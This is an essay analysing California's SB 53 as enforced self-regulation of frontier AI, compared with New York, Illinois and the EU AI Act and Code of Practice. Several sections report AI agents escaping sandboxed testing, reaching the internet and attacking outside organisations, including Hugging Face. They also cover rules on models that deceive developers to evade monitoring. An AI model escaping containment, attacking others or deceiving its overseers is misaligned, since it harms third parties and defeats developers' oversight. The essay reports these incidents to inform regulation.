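California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) specifies what a large AI developer's safety framework must cover but lets the developer write its own rules and decide how much safety to promise. The state can penalise the developer for breaking those rules. The criminologist John Braithwaite proposed this kind of arrangement in 1982 and called it enforced self-regulation.

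Braithwaite thought that government inspectors rarely understood a company's operations as well as its staff did, and that general rules fitted individual companies badly. But he doubted that companies would punish themselves. He wanted each company to write its own rules and submit them to a regulator, which would send them back if they were too lax. Once the regulator had approved a rule, breaking it would be an offence.

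The US regulates underground coal mines roughly this way. Each operator writes a ventilation plan suited to its mine, and federal officials must approve the plan and any revisions. They can penalise an operator for departing from the approved plan, much as they would for breaking a federal safety standard.

California lets developers adopt and replace their frameworks without an official's approval. Braithwaite foresaw that companies would try to write rules that helped them evade the spirit of the law, and requiring approval was his main protection against that.

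There is a reasonable case for California's lighter version. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, argues that legislating too early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave society exposed. The law makes companies disclose what they do, which is meant to give legislators the evidence they lack. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

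### Who must write a framework, and what goes in it

The act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to "frontier models", which are models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including both the original training run and later fine-tuning. A developer of such a model is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

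Only large developers need a framework, so a start-up with revenue of $400 million could train an equally dangerous model without one. It would still have to publish a basic report when it released the model, report serious incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clause applies only to large developers.

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and conspicuously publish a framework that describes how it approaches ten topics:

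1. using national, international and industry standards
2. defining capability thresholds and assessing models against them
3. applying safeguards based on those assessments
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
5. using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
6. updating the framework
7. protecting unreleased model weights
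8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry all this out
10. managing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, including models that get around oversight.

The act sets no required level of safety for any of these. A company must describe its thresholds but can set them as high as it likes. It must also describe how it uses third parties, though CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules, reads the law as leaving their use optional. Ziosi and colleagues list how much detail a framework needs among the choices California still has to make.

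In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and much more demanding California bill. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, have safety protocols in place before training began, and undergo annual independent audits. SB 53 includes none of these requirements.

The new law does give outsiders more information. By the time a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, their results, how outside evaluators were involved, and any other steps it took to follow the framework. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

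The company writes all of these summaries itself. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to check whether a company follows its framework and must depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Newsom conceded that the law "does a little, not enough".

### False statements, whistleblowers and the Attorney General

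SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. It also forbids large developers to mislead anyone about whether they follow their own frameworks. These rules apply even when no customer or purchase is involved, so they avoid one difficulty of ordinary deception law.

But the rule does not apply to a statement that the company made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a competent audit finds no route from a developer's test environment to the internet, and the developer announces that there is none. If an AI agent later finds one, the exception probably protects the developer. It would not if engineers had already been reporting escapes for weeks.

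The exception covers only statements. A company that honestly misreads its framework and skips a required test has still violated it, although the penalty depends on the severity of the violation.

The whistleblower rules protect employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against such an employee for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a superior about a violation of the law that the employee reasonably suspects. Since breaking the framework is a violation, a safety researcher who learns that a promised test was never run can report this to the state as well as the company.

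An employee who suffers retaliation for making a report can sue. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, for example, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Employees outside safety roles can't use these rules, but an older California statute protects workers generally when they report violations of the law.

Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalties. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that similar laws in New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits, while California's does not. The difference may matter because California's Unfair Competition Law covers any "unlawful" business practice. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court let private plaintiffs use that law to sue over violations of a statute they could not enforce directly. A customer who lost money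 might therefore try to sue a developer for breaking its framework, and ask for a refund and an order to stop. The argument appears untested, and a court might decide that the legislature wanted to leave enforcement to the Attorney General.

### Weakening a threshold in thirty days

Suppose a company's framework forbids it to release a model that scores above 20% on a test of dangerous biological knowledge, unless outside experts have tried and failed to break the model's safeguards. On day 0, its leaders approve a revised framework that raises the limit to 40%. On day 1, the company releases a model that scored 30%, without outside testing. On day 30, it publishes the revised framework and a justification.

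The weakening itself is lawful. A large developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the modified text and a justification within 30 days. The act does not define a material modification, as Zhu notes, and it sets no standard for the justification. A justification such as "Our main competitors use a limit of 40%" might be enough. The company would break this rule if it published late or gave no justification.

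The release on day 1 is a harder case. The Attorney General can seek a penalty if a company fails to comply with "its own frontier AI framework", but the act does not specify whether that means the version on the company's website or the version its leaders have approved.

The company has a good argument that the new text already applied. The act defines a framework as "documented" protocols, not published ones, and it gives a company 30 days to publish a change after making it. If the old text remained binding until publication, the deadline would have little purpose, because an unpublished change would have no effect.

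The state could answer that the act requires a company to comply with and publish the same framework. The legislature also told courts to interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes. Transparency is the main one, and the public cannot hold a company to a text that nobody outside has seen. On balance, the company's argument fits the wording better, so the old limit probably stops binding on day 0. A cautious company would not rely on that reading until a court rules on it.

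The rule on false statements makes the gap riskier for the company. Its report on the new model has to cover the steps it took to fulfil its framework. If the report says that the model "complies with our framework" while the website still shows the 20% limit, the claim would mislead readers who have only the old text, even though it is true of the new one. The company can most easily avoid this by publishing the new framework on day 1.

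The company also needs records of what its leaders approved and when. If they approved the new limit on day 2, the release violated the old limit under any interpretation of the act.

A company can close the gap voluntarily, because its framework must explain how it makes updates and the company must comply with that explanation. If the framework states that no revision takes effect before publication, the release on day 1 would be a breach. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has such a rule, but the company treats that policy as voluntary. In its framework for California, OpenAI promises only to publish material changes and justifications within 30 days of the update. A company could also remove a stricter amendment clause, though it would have to follow the clause while doing so.

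### A penalty worth ten minutes of revenue

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI was bringing in revenue at a rate of about $50 billion a year. At that rate, OpenAI takes in $1 million in about ten and a half minutes.

OpenAI takes in about $960 million a week. If skipping a promised test let it release a model a week early, and that raised the week's revenue by 1%, it would gain $9.6 million in sales. That is more than nine times the maximum penalty for one violation, even if the Attorney General were certain to find out and win.

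The total could be larger if a court found many violations, but the act does not specify how to count them. Skipping a test might count as one violation, or as one for each model that should have been tested. SB 1047 would have capped penalties at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the caps would have been $100 million and $300 million.

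Companies have other reasons to comply. If a court found that a developer broke its safety framework, the developer could lose customers and face shareholder lawsuits. SB 53 also leaves other legal remedies in place, so the Attorney General could argue that breaking a framework is an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law and ask a judge to order the company to stop. An order that delayed a release would cost a company with OpenAI's revenue far more than $1 million.

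### Two frameworks at one company

Large developers have responded to SB 53 by writing a second document. In May 2026, OpenAI published a compliance framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, alongside its older Preparedness Framework. The company describes the new document as its official framework under California law and as a public summary of the one it maintains under the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI says it will keep using the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including where its practices go beyond what the law requires.

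| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, AI that improves AI | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Levels | High and Critical | Tiers 1 to 3, with none yet for manipulation |
| What OpenAI promises when risk is too high | Safeguards before release at High, and a halt to development at Critical until it has specified adequate controls | No release until further safeguards "sufficiently minimize risk" |

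The two documents overlap heavily, and their descriptions of a Tier 3 cyber model and a Critical model are almost the same. But the new Frontier Governance Framework does not repeat the promise to "halt further development" when a model reaches that level. If SB 53 covers only the new framework, California can't penalise OpenAI for breaking its strongest promise.

Anthropic has a similar arrangement. According to Zhu, it published four versions of its Frontier Compliance Framework between December 2025 and July 2026. In the framework, Anthropic promises to publish a changelog with justifications within 30 days of a material update. Its promises to delay development are in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy.

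The Attorney General could argue that the act covers both of a company's documents. The act defines a framework by its content, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework fits that definition well. In the act's opening findings, the legislature used the term "frontier AI frameworks" for the documents that companies had already published voluntarily. OpenAI also writes that its two frameworks "together describe" its practices.

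OpenAI could reply that the act requires "a" framework and that it has clearly said which document is its framework. It could also argue that making every voluntary promise enforceable would encourage companies to delete the ones the law doesn't require. Both sides have reasonable arguments, and a court might take a position in between. For example, the Frontier Governance Framework refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details on how OpenAI decides on releases, and a judge could treat that appendix as part of the binding text.

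SB 53 took effect in January, and the Preparedness Framework was the obvious candidate for OpenAI's legal framework until May. If it was, OpenAI may have removed its promise to halt from the law's coverage by switching to a different framework, without rewording the promise. That switch would arguably be a material modification, which the company had to justify publicly.

Having two documents lets a company experiment with ambitious promises in the voluntary one without risking a penalty each time an idea proves unworkable. But one advantage Braithwaite saw in his scheme was that companies would no longer have to work with two rulebooks, the government's and their own. Under California's version, a company writes both documents and has a strong incentive to put its most cautious wording in the one the state can enforce.

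### The Midas Project's allegations

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks changes to AI companies' policies, has accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 in both periods. Its first allegation, in February 2026, concerned the misalignment safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI called its framework's wording on those safeguards ambiguous. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) covers the legal side of the dispute.

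OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53. It read the safeguards as applying only to models with long-range autonomy, and cited indirect tests and the judgement of its Safety Advisory Group as evidence that this model lacked that autonomy. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not be sure the model lacked it, because an earlier and weaker model already led public benchmarks for autonomous tasks. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

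SB 53 has no rule for interpreting an ambiguous framework. In contract cases, courts often interpret unclear wording against the party that wrote it. When the state seeks a penalty, they tend to ask whether the defendant had fair warning that its conduct was illegal, which favours the defendant. Under SB 53, the defendant also wrote the framework, so if courts gave it the benefit of the doubt, it could protect itself by writing unclearly. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law lets a company choose its own plan and change it as needed.

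The second set of allegations came in September and concerned the new Frontier Governance Framework. Forlini and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6, and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a risk tier for any of them. OpenAI had instead assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework and classed Astra as Critical for cybersecurity. The Midas Project pointed out that this older framework does not assess loss of control.

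OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and that the newer document explains how its practices align with specific regulations.

That reply does not fully answer the allegation. OpenAI had named the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under California law, and the act requires it to summarise its assessments under that framework whenever it releases a new frontier model. The omission may be minor for cyber risk, since readers can tell from the definitions that a Critical model probably belongs in Tier 3, but they had no equivalent result for loss of control.

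OpenAI's own wording gives it some defence. It promises to use tiers to estimate risks only "where appropriate and practicable", and describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. It does not expressly promise to publish a tier for each model. If OpenAI assessed these models for loss of control and left the results out of its reports, it probably broke the disclosure rule. If it didn't assess them, the state would have to show that an assessment was appropriate and practicable, which is harder. Outsiders can't tell which happened.

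If a court counted each of the three releases as one violation, OpenAI's maximum penalty would be $3 million, about half an hour's revenue. If it counted each of the four risk categories separately for each model, the maximum would be $12 million, about two hours' revenue.

### Why OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face attack

California concluded that the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The attack seems like the kind of event that a frontier AI law should cover.

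A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The act recognises only four kinds of incident:

| Kind of incident | Why the attack apparently did not qualify |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights, causing death or injury | Nobody is known to have died or been injured |
| A catastrophic risk comes true, with more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | The known harm was far smaller |
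| A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but again without known injuries |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring this out, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Breaking out through a software flaw is not clearly deception |

The fourth kind comes closest, because somebody could argue that agents that escaped unnoticed had deceived OpenAI. But the state would have to show that the escape met every part of that definition. The other three kinds cover an incident only after people have been hurt or property damage is enormous. A company may therefore not have to report a near miss, even one that reveals a serious weakness.

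An incident that a company does not have to report can still breach its framework. OpenAI states in its Frontier Governance Framework that "model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning that models run in isolation with limited outgoing connections. Agents reached the internet and attacked another company, which is at least some evidence against that statement. OpenAI could answer that a default allows exceptions, and that the sentence comes from a passage about insider threats. California relied on other laws when it sued OpenAI in November.

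In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also links the request to the hack. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, thinks Newsom should have signed SB 1047 in the first place.

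The public may learn a little more about other incidents from 1 January 2027, when the Office of Emergency Services must start producing an annual report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The report will combine the cases and leave out names, and it need not mention events that developers had no duty to report.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter than California's law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited companies from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. A company could not have met this minimum standard just by following its own framework.

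The prohibition never took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with legislators, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The amendment repealed the original text and replaced it with one close to California's, including the same ten topics and the same 30 days to publish a material change (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). The amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026).

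Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The act takes effect in January 2027, but large developers' framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's law is therefore the only one of the three in force in December 2026.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
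|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to follow a framework from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Normal deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million for a first violation, up to $3 million after that |
| Whistleblower rules in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Main addition to California's model | | A supervisory office that can make rules | An annual independent audit |

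Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) is the source for the Illinois penalties. The other details of the Illinois law come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which gives large developers the same 30 days to publish and justify a material change.

All three states will therefore have a gap between when a company changes its framework and when it publishes the change. New York may be best able to close this gap because its law creates an office within the Department of Financial Services that can make rules. The office might be able to require that a revision take effect only on publication. Large developers will pay for the office and must file a disclosure statement with it before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement identifies the company, its owners and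 its contacts, so filing it does not mean the office has approved the company's safety plans.

New York's wording is also slightly stricter. A framework must describe "in detail" how a company "handles" each topic, while California's law requires it to describe only how the company "approaches" each one. A regulator could use this difference to reject a framework that contains only general statements, but New York's law still doesn't set a level of safety that companies must meet.

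MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI supports this shared model as the basis for a national standard and calls the process "reverse federalism". Developers sell their models nationwide, so they will probably find it simplest to follow one set of practices everywhere. Davis Wright Tremaine already describes the three laws as a de facto national standard. Michigan and Massachusetts were considering similar bills when CSIS completed its comparison in June 2026.

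### Federal preemption

Congress has not overridden these laws, though it can through preemption, the principle that valid federal law displaces conflicting state law. In 2025, legislators considered a bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99–1 that July to remove preemption from it (Dunne, 2026, *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*).

President Trump then tried to discourage the states with an executive order, signed on 11 December 2025. It directed federal agencies to challenge state laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order also created a task force to bring lawsuits and set out ways to withhold federal money from states with laws the administration considers onerous. In Dunne's view,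 it led Colorado, Utah and Texas to narrow or roll back AI legislation, but did not stop New York or Illinois from completing theirs.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force would have to persuade a court that SB 53 conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute. The administration asked Congress for a preemption law in March 2026, and three months later it created a voluntary scheme through which companies can give the government early access to their models. That scheme does not obviously conflict with a state law requiring companies to publish a framework and follow it.

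In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, that might replace the state laws with something stronger. By Dunne's account, it would turn the states' shared model into federal law, have a federal body license the organisations that audit large developers, and preempt other state legislation. Companies would still be legally required to disclose how they manage risk, but a federal body would oversee this. A law that preempted the states without replacing their rules would make following a framework voluntary again. In November, Ziosi and colleagues still described the federal government as grappling with how to regulate frontier AI.

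Even without new legislation, SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a developer. If a developer's framework promised a particular safeguard on every model, and the Pentagon bought a version under a contract that required the company to remove that safeguard, California probably could not penalise the company for honouring the contract. Such a conflict is easy to imagine, because the Pentagon has already pressed for contracts that allow "any lawful use".

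## Minimum standards, audits and who sets them

A minimum standard limits how far a company can weaken its own policy. If a regulator had set a 30% limit on a biology test for every developer, the company that raised its own limit from 20% to 40% under California's law could still have raised it to 25%. But it would have needed outside testing for any model that scored above 30%, whatever its own policy said. Outsiders would know the minimum to expect without following every revision.

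A minimum also eases competitive pressure, because each company knows its rivals can't lawfully go below it either. But somebody has to set it, check that companies meet it and update it as models change. California's SB 53 sets no minimum. The European Union has gone further, although it still lets companies decide how much risk is acceptable.

### What the EU AI Act fixes

The EU AI Act (2024) places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and maintain adequate cybersecurity, and a company can't remove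 these duties by publishing a new safety framework.

Words such as "adequate" leave much unspecified. The EU fills in the detail with a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a signatory must do about systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the chapter as "a minimum standard of practice". The table shows which parts the chapter fixes and which it leaves to the company.

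| | Fixed by the Code | Decided by the company |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Every signatory must assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation | Which other systemic risks its model poses |
| Acceptable risk | The company must write down and justify its criteria, and use them to decide whether to proceed | The criteria themselves |
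| Safeguards | They must keep the risk acceptable under those criteria | Which safeguards to use at each level of risk |
| Timing | A full risk assessment before release, with lighter tests throughout the model's life | When to run the lighter tests |
| Revisions | A changelog explaining how and why the framework changed, with a version number and date | The content of the new version, as long as the framework stays "at least state-of-the-art" |

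A company willing to tolerate a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe could write down that limit, argue for it and follow it. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, could reject the argument, but the Code gives the Office no figure to apply instead. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) similarly complains that the Office enforces rules whose key terms the providers partly define.

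The requirement to stay "at least state-of-the-art" is the closest thing to a minimum standard for the whole framework. If a company raised its limit on the biology test from 20% to 40% while its main competitors stayed at 20%, it would struggle to argue that it still met the requirement. If they all moved to 40% together, they could argue that the state of the art had changed. The Office could answer that a method doesn't become outdated because companies stop using it. This dispute is unresolved, so it is unclear whether the requirement would prevent companies from loosening their limits together.

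Signatories must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework, and of each update, within five business days of confirming it. They must also review the framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if, for example, a near miss suggests that the risk from one of their models is unacceptable. The review must cover every time the company did not follow its framework, and why. No American state requires a company to keep such a record of its breaches.

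The public gets much less information than the Office. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "as necessary". The Office could therefore learn about a weakened commitment months before the public does, or the public might never find out.

### Signing the Code and refusing to sign

Companies choose whether to sign the Code. Those that sign can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, which the Commission expects will reduce their paperwork and give them more legal certainty. But Samwald and colleagues state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so a company could in principle follow the Code and still breach the Act.

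The Commission can fine a company for infringing the Act, but a breach of the Code alone is not an infringement. A company that breached the Code would still have to find another way to prove that it had met its duties. Under Article 101, the Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. TechInformed noted that the first list contained no Chinese companies. Meta is not on the list. The company's Joel Kaplan objected to "legal uncertainties" and to measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*).

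Meta still has to comply with the Act, as Euronews (2025) pointed out, and must use other adequate means to show the Commission that it does. The same would apply to a signatory that left the Code. Unlike a company that drops a purely voluntary promise, it would still have to meet its duties under Article 55.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for new models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, require companies to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that evaluators can get access to source code.

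The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026)). For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, that is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. The limit is based on turnover in the previous financial year, so it lags behind when revenue is growing quickly. Even so, a fine near the limit would far exceed what a developer could expect to gain by skipping a test to release a model a week early.

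Article 93 of the Act also gives the Commission a way to stop a company from rewriting a promise. If a provider offers during talks with the Commission to take measures against a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer binding by a formal decision. The company could not then cancel it by publishing a new version of its framework. The Commission would have to find a serious enough concern to open those talks, so this works for a particular danger rather than a whole framework.

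So far, the Commission has mostly asked questions. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as the AI Office's first choice and formal powers as a fallback. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). The Commission did not name the companies, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

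The attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents on outside organisations are the first real test of the EU's AI rules. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies, and that it was unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The Code asks signatories to manage risk throughout a model's life, including development before release, but a voluntary code can't extend the Act. A company could therefore argue that an experimental model was outside the Commission's authority when it escaped.

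By late November, the Commission had asked both companies for more detail, including how many incidents had occurred and how they had changed their safety practices in response. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also summarises an open letter urging the EU to use its full range of powers, up to fines and removal from the market. The signatories point out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to verify those declarations.

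That would take more people. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement of the AI Act began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a secure channel for whistleblowers. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies.

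The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the AI Omnibus. According to the European Commission, the Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. It did not delay enforcement against providers of the most advanced models.

### How a technical standard becomes binding

Legislatures rarely write technical detail themselves, but they can refer to an expert body's standard. Nobody has to follow the standard until a law, contract or other arrangement gives them a reason to.

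In the EU, the Commission asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write a "harmonised" standard and then publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. A company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the law. It may choose another method, but then it has to prove that method is good enough.

American agencies often make a standard compulsory by naming it in a regulation. For example, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires reactor operators to follow parts of an engineering society's code for boilers and pressure vessels. Under federal rules, such a reference covers only the edition the agency approved. If the society publishes a looser edition, the old one remains the law until the agency adopts the new one.

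SB 53 enforces whichever framework the company currently has. A legislature could instead borrow the older method and require a developer to follow the framework it filed on a particular date until a regulator accepts a replacement. This would stop a company from lowering its standard without approval, even if the law set no minimum for the first version.

Buyers can also make a standard binding. Since November 2025, the Pentagon has been phasing in a contract clause that makes many contractors meet a federal cybersecurity standard with 110 requirements, and some need a certificate from an outside assessor. A government could likewise buy AI only from developers that meet a safety standard. But it may also use its purchasing power to loosen restrictions, as the dispute over Claude shows.

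Insurers have long set standards. American fire insurers backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories in the 1890s, because faulty electrical equipment was costing them money. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, now combines insurance for AI agents with audits against a standard it helped write. But insurers can also refuse to cover AI risks. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI.

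### Standards for managing risk and standards for acceptable risk

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the best-known international standard for AI management. It requires an organisation to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, keep records, run internal audits and correct problems. Outside auditors can certify that an organisation does these things, and Anthropic and other developers have obtained certificates.

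The standard does not set a maximum acceptable level of risk. Suppose one developer accepts a 1% yearly chance that its model will contribute to a catastrophe, and another accepts one in a million. Both could be certified if they documented their criteria and followed their procedures. Either could also change its criteria through the proper process and keep its certificate.

Under American and European guidance for large aircraft, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing is acceptable only if its probability is around one in a billion per flight hour or less. Manufacturers can choose their own designs, but they cannot set this limit themselves. No regulator has set a comparable figure for frontier AI.

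Management standards can still do some good. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash compared roughly 3,000 American industrial plants, some of which were certified under ISO 14001, the equivalent standard for environmental management. Auditors for that standard check a plant's procedures, not its emissions. Certified plants nonetheless reduced their pollution more than the others, after the researchers adjusted for the kinds of plant that sought certification. But pollution laws already limited what those plants could emit, so the study doesn't show that procedures work without a minimum standard.

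European harmonised standards for AI are late. In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver them by April 2025, but the two bodies missed the deadline. They then adopted emergency measures to try to finish the main standards by the end of 2026. The delay was one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. One of the drafts covers quality management, because ISO/IEC 42001 was not written to meet the Act's requirements.

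These standards would not settle what frontier developers must do, because the 2023 request covered high-risk systems, not the most advanced models. For those models, Article 55 lets companies rely on the Code until a harmonised standard exists. There is no official technical standard yet, but METR (2025) has published a template framework that marks which passages come from the Code or the Act.

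### What auditors check, and who pays them

An auditor can check a company against its own framework, a management standard, the law or a fixed level of safety. Checking against the company's own framework is the simplest option, but it is weak if the framework keeps changing. Zhu warns that an auditor who reads only the current text accepts every unannounced change as the new baseline. If a company promised quarterly tests in January and cut them to one a year in June, an auditor who checked only the current text in December would find full compliance.

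Audits of any kind are still uncommon in the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues scored seven of the twelve companies 0% on involving internal auditors. Only Anthropic described a senior risk officer in any detail.

The law is starting to require outside scrutiny, but the rules differ in what the outsider must examine. The EU Code generally requires independent experts to evaluate the model itself, unless a similar model is already known to be safe enough or the company can't find a qualified evaluator. Such an evaluator may learn that a model is dangerous without learning whether the company followed its framework. Of the three American state laws, only Illinois's will require an independent audit.

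U.S. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September 2026 that would create an AI Safety Board within the Department of Commerce. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that the bill would allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, or about $91 million for a violation that lasted a year. Unlike California's fixed maximum, a daily penalty keeps growing until the company complies.

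The developer normally chooses and pays the auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested how much this matters at 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under this system, the auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while independent measurements put the figure at 59%.

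For about half of the plants, chosen at random, the researchers changed the auditors' incentives. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the source of the auditors' pay mattered by itself.

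A similar arrangement for AI would have developers pay a levy to a regulator, which would then assign auditors and check some of their work. It would be harder to run, since there are few qualified auditors and many have worked for the developers. It would also need a clear limit. The Gujarat researchers could detect false reports because the law set a pollution limit and a second person could repeat the measurement.

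### A duty to list every change

Regulators could make revisions easier to follow without setting a minimum. Zhu proposes an "enumeration duty", under which a company would list every material change to a commitment and say whether it made the commitment stronger or weaker. For Microsoft's change to its review schedule, an entry might look like this:

| Commitment | Old text | New text | Direction |
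|---|---|---|---|
| Discuss possible improvements to the framework | At least every six months | At least every 12 months | Weaker |

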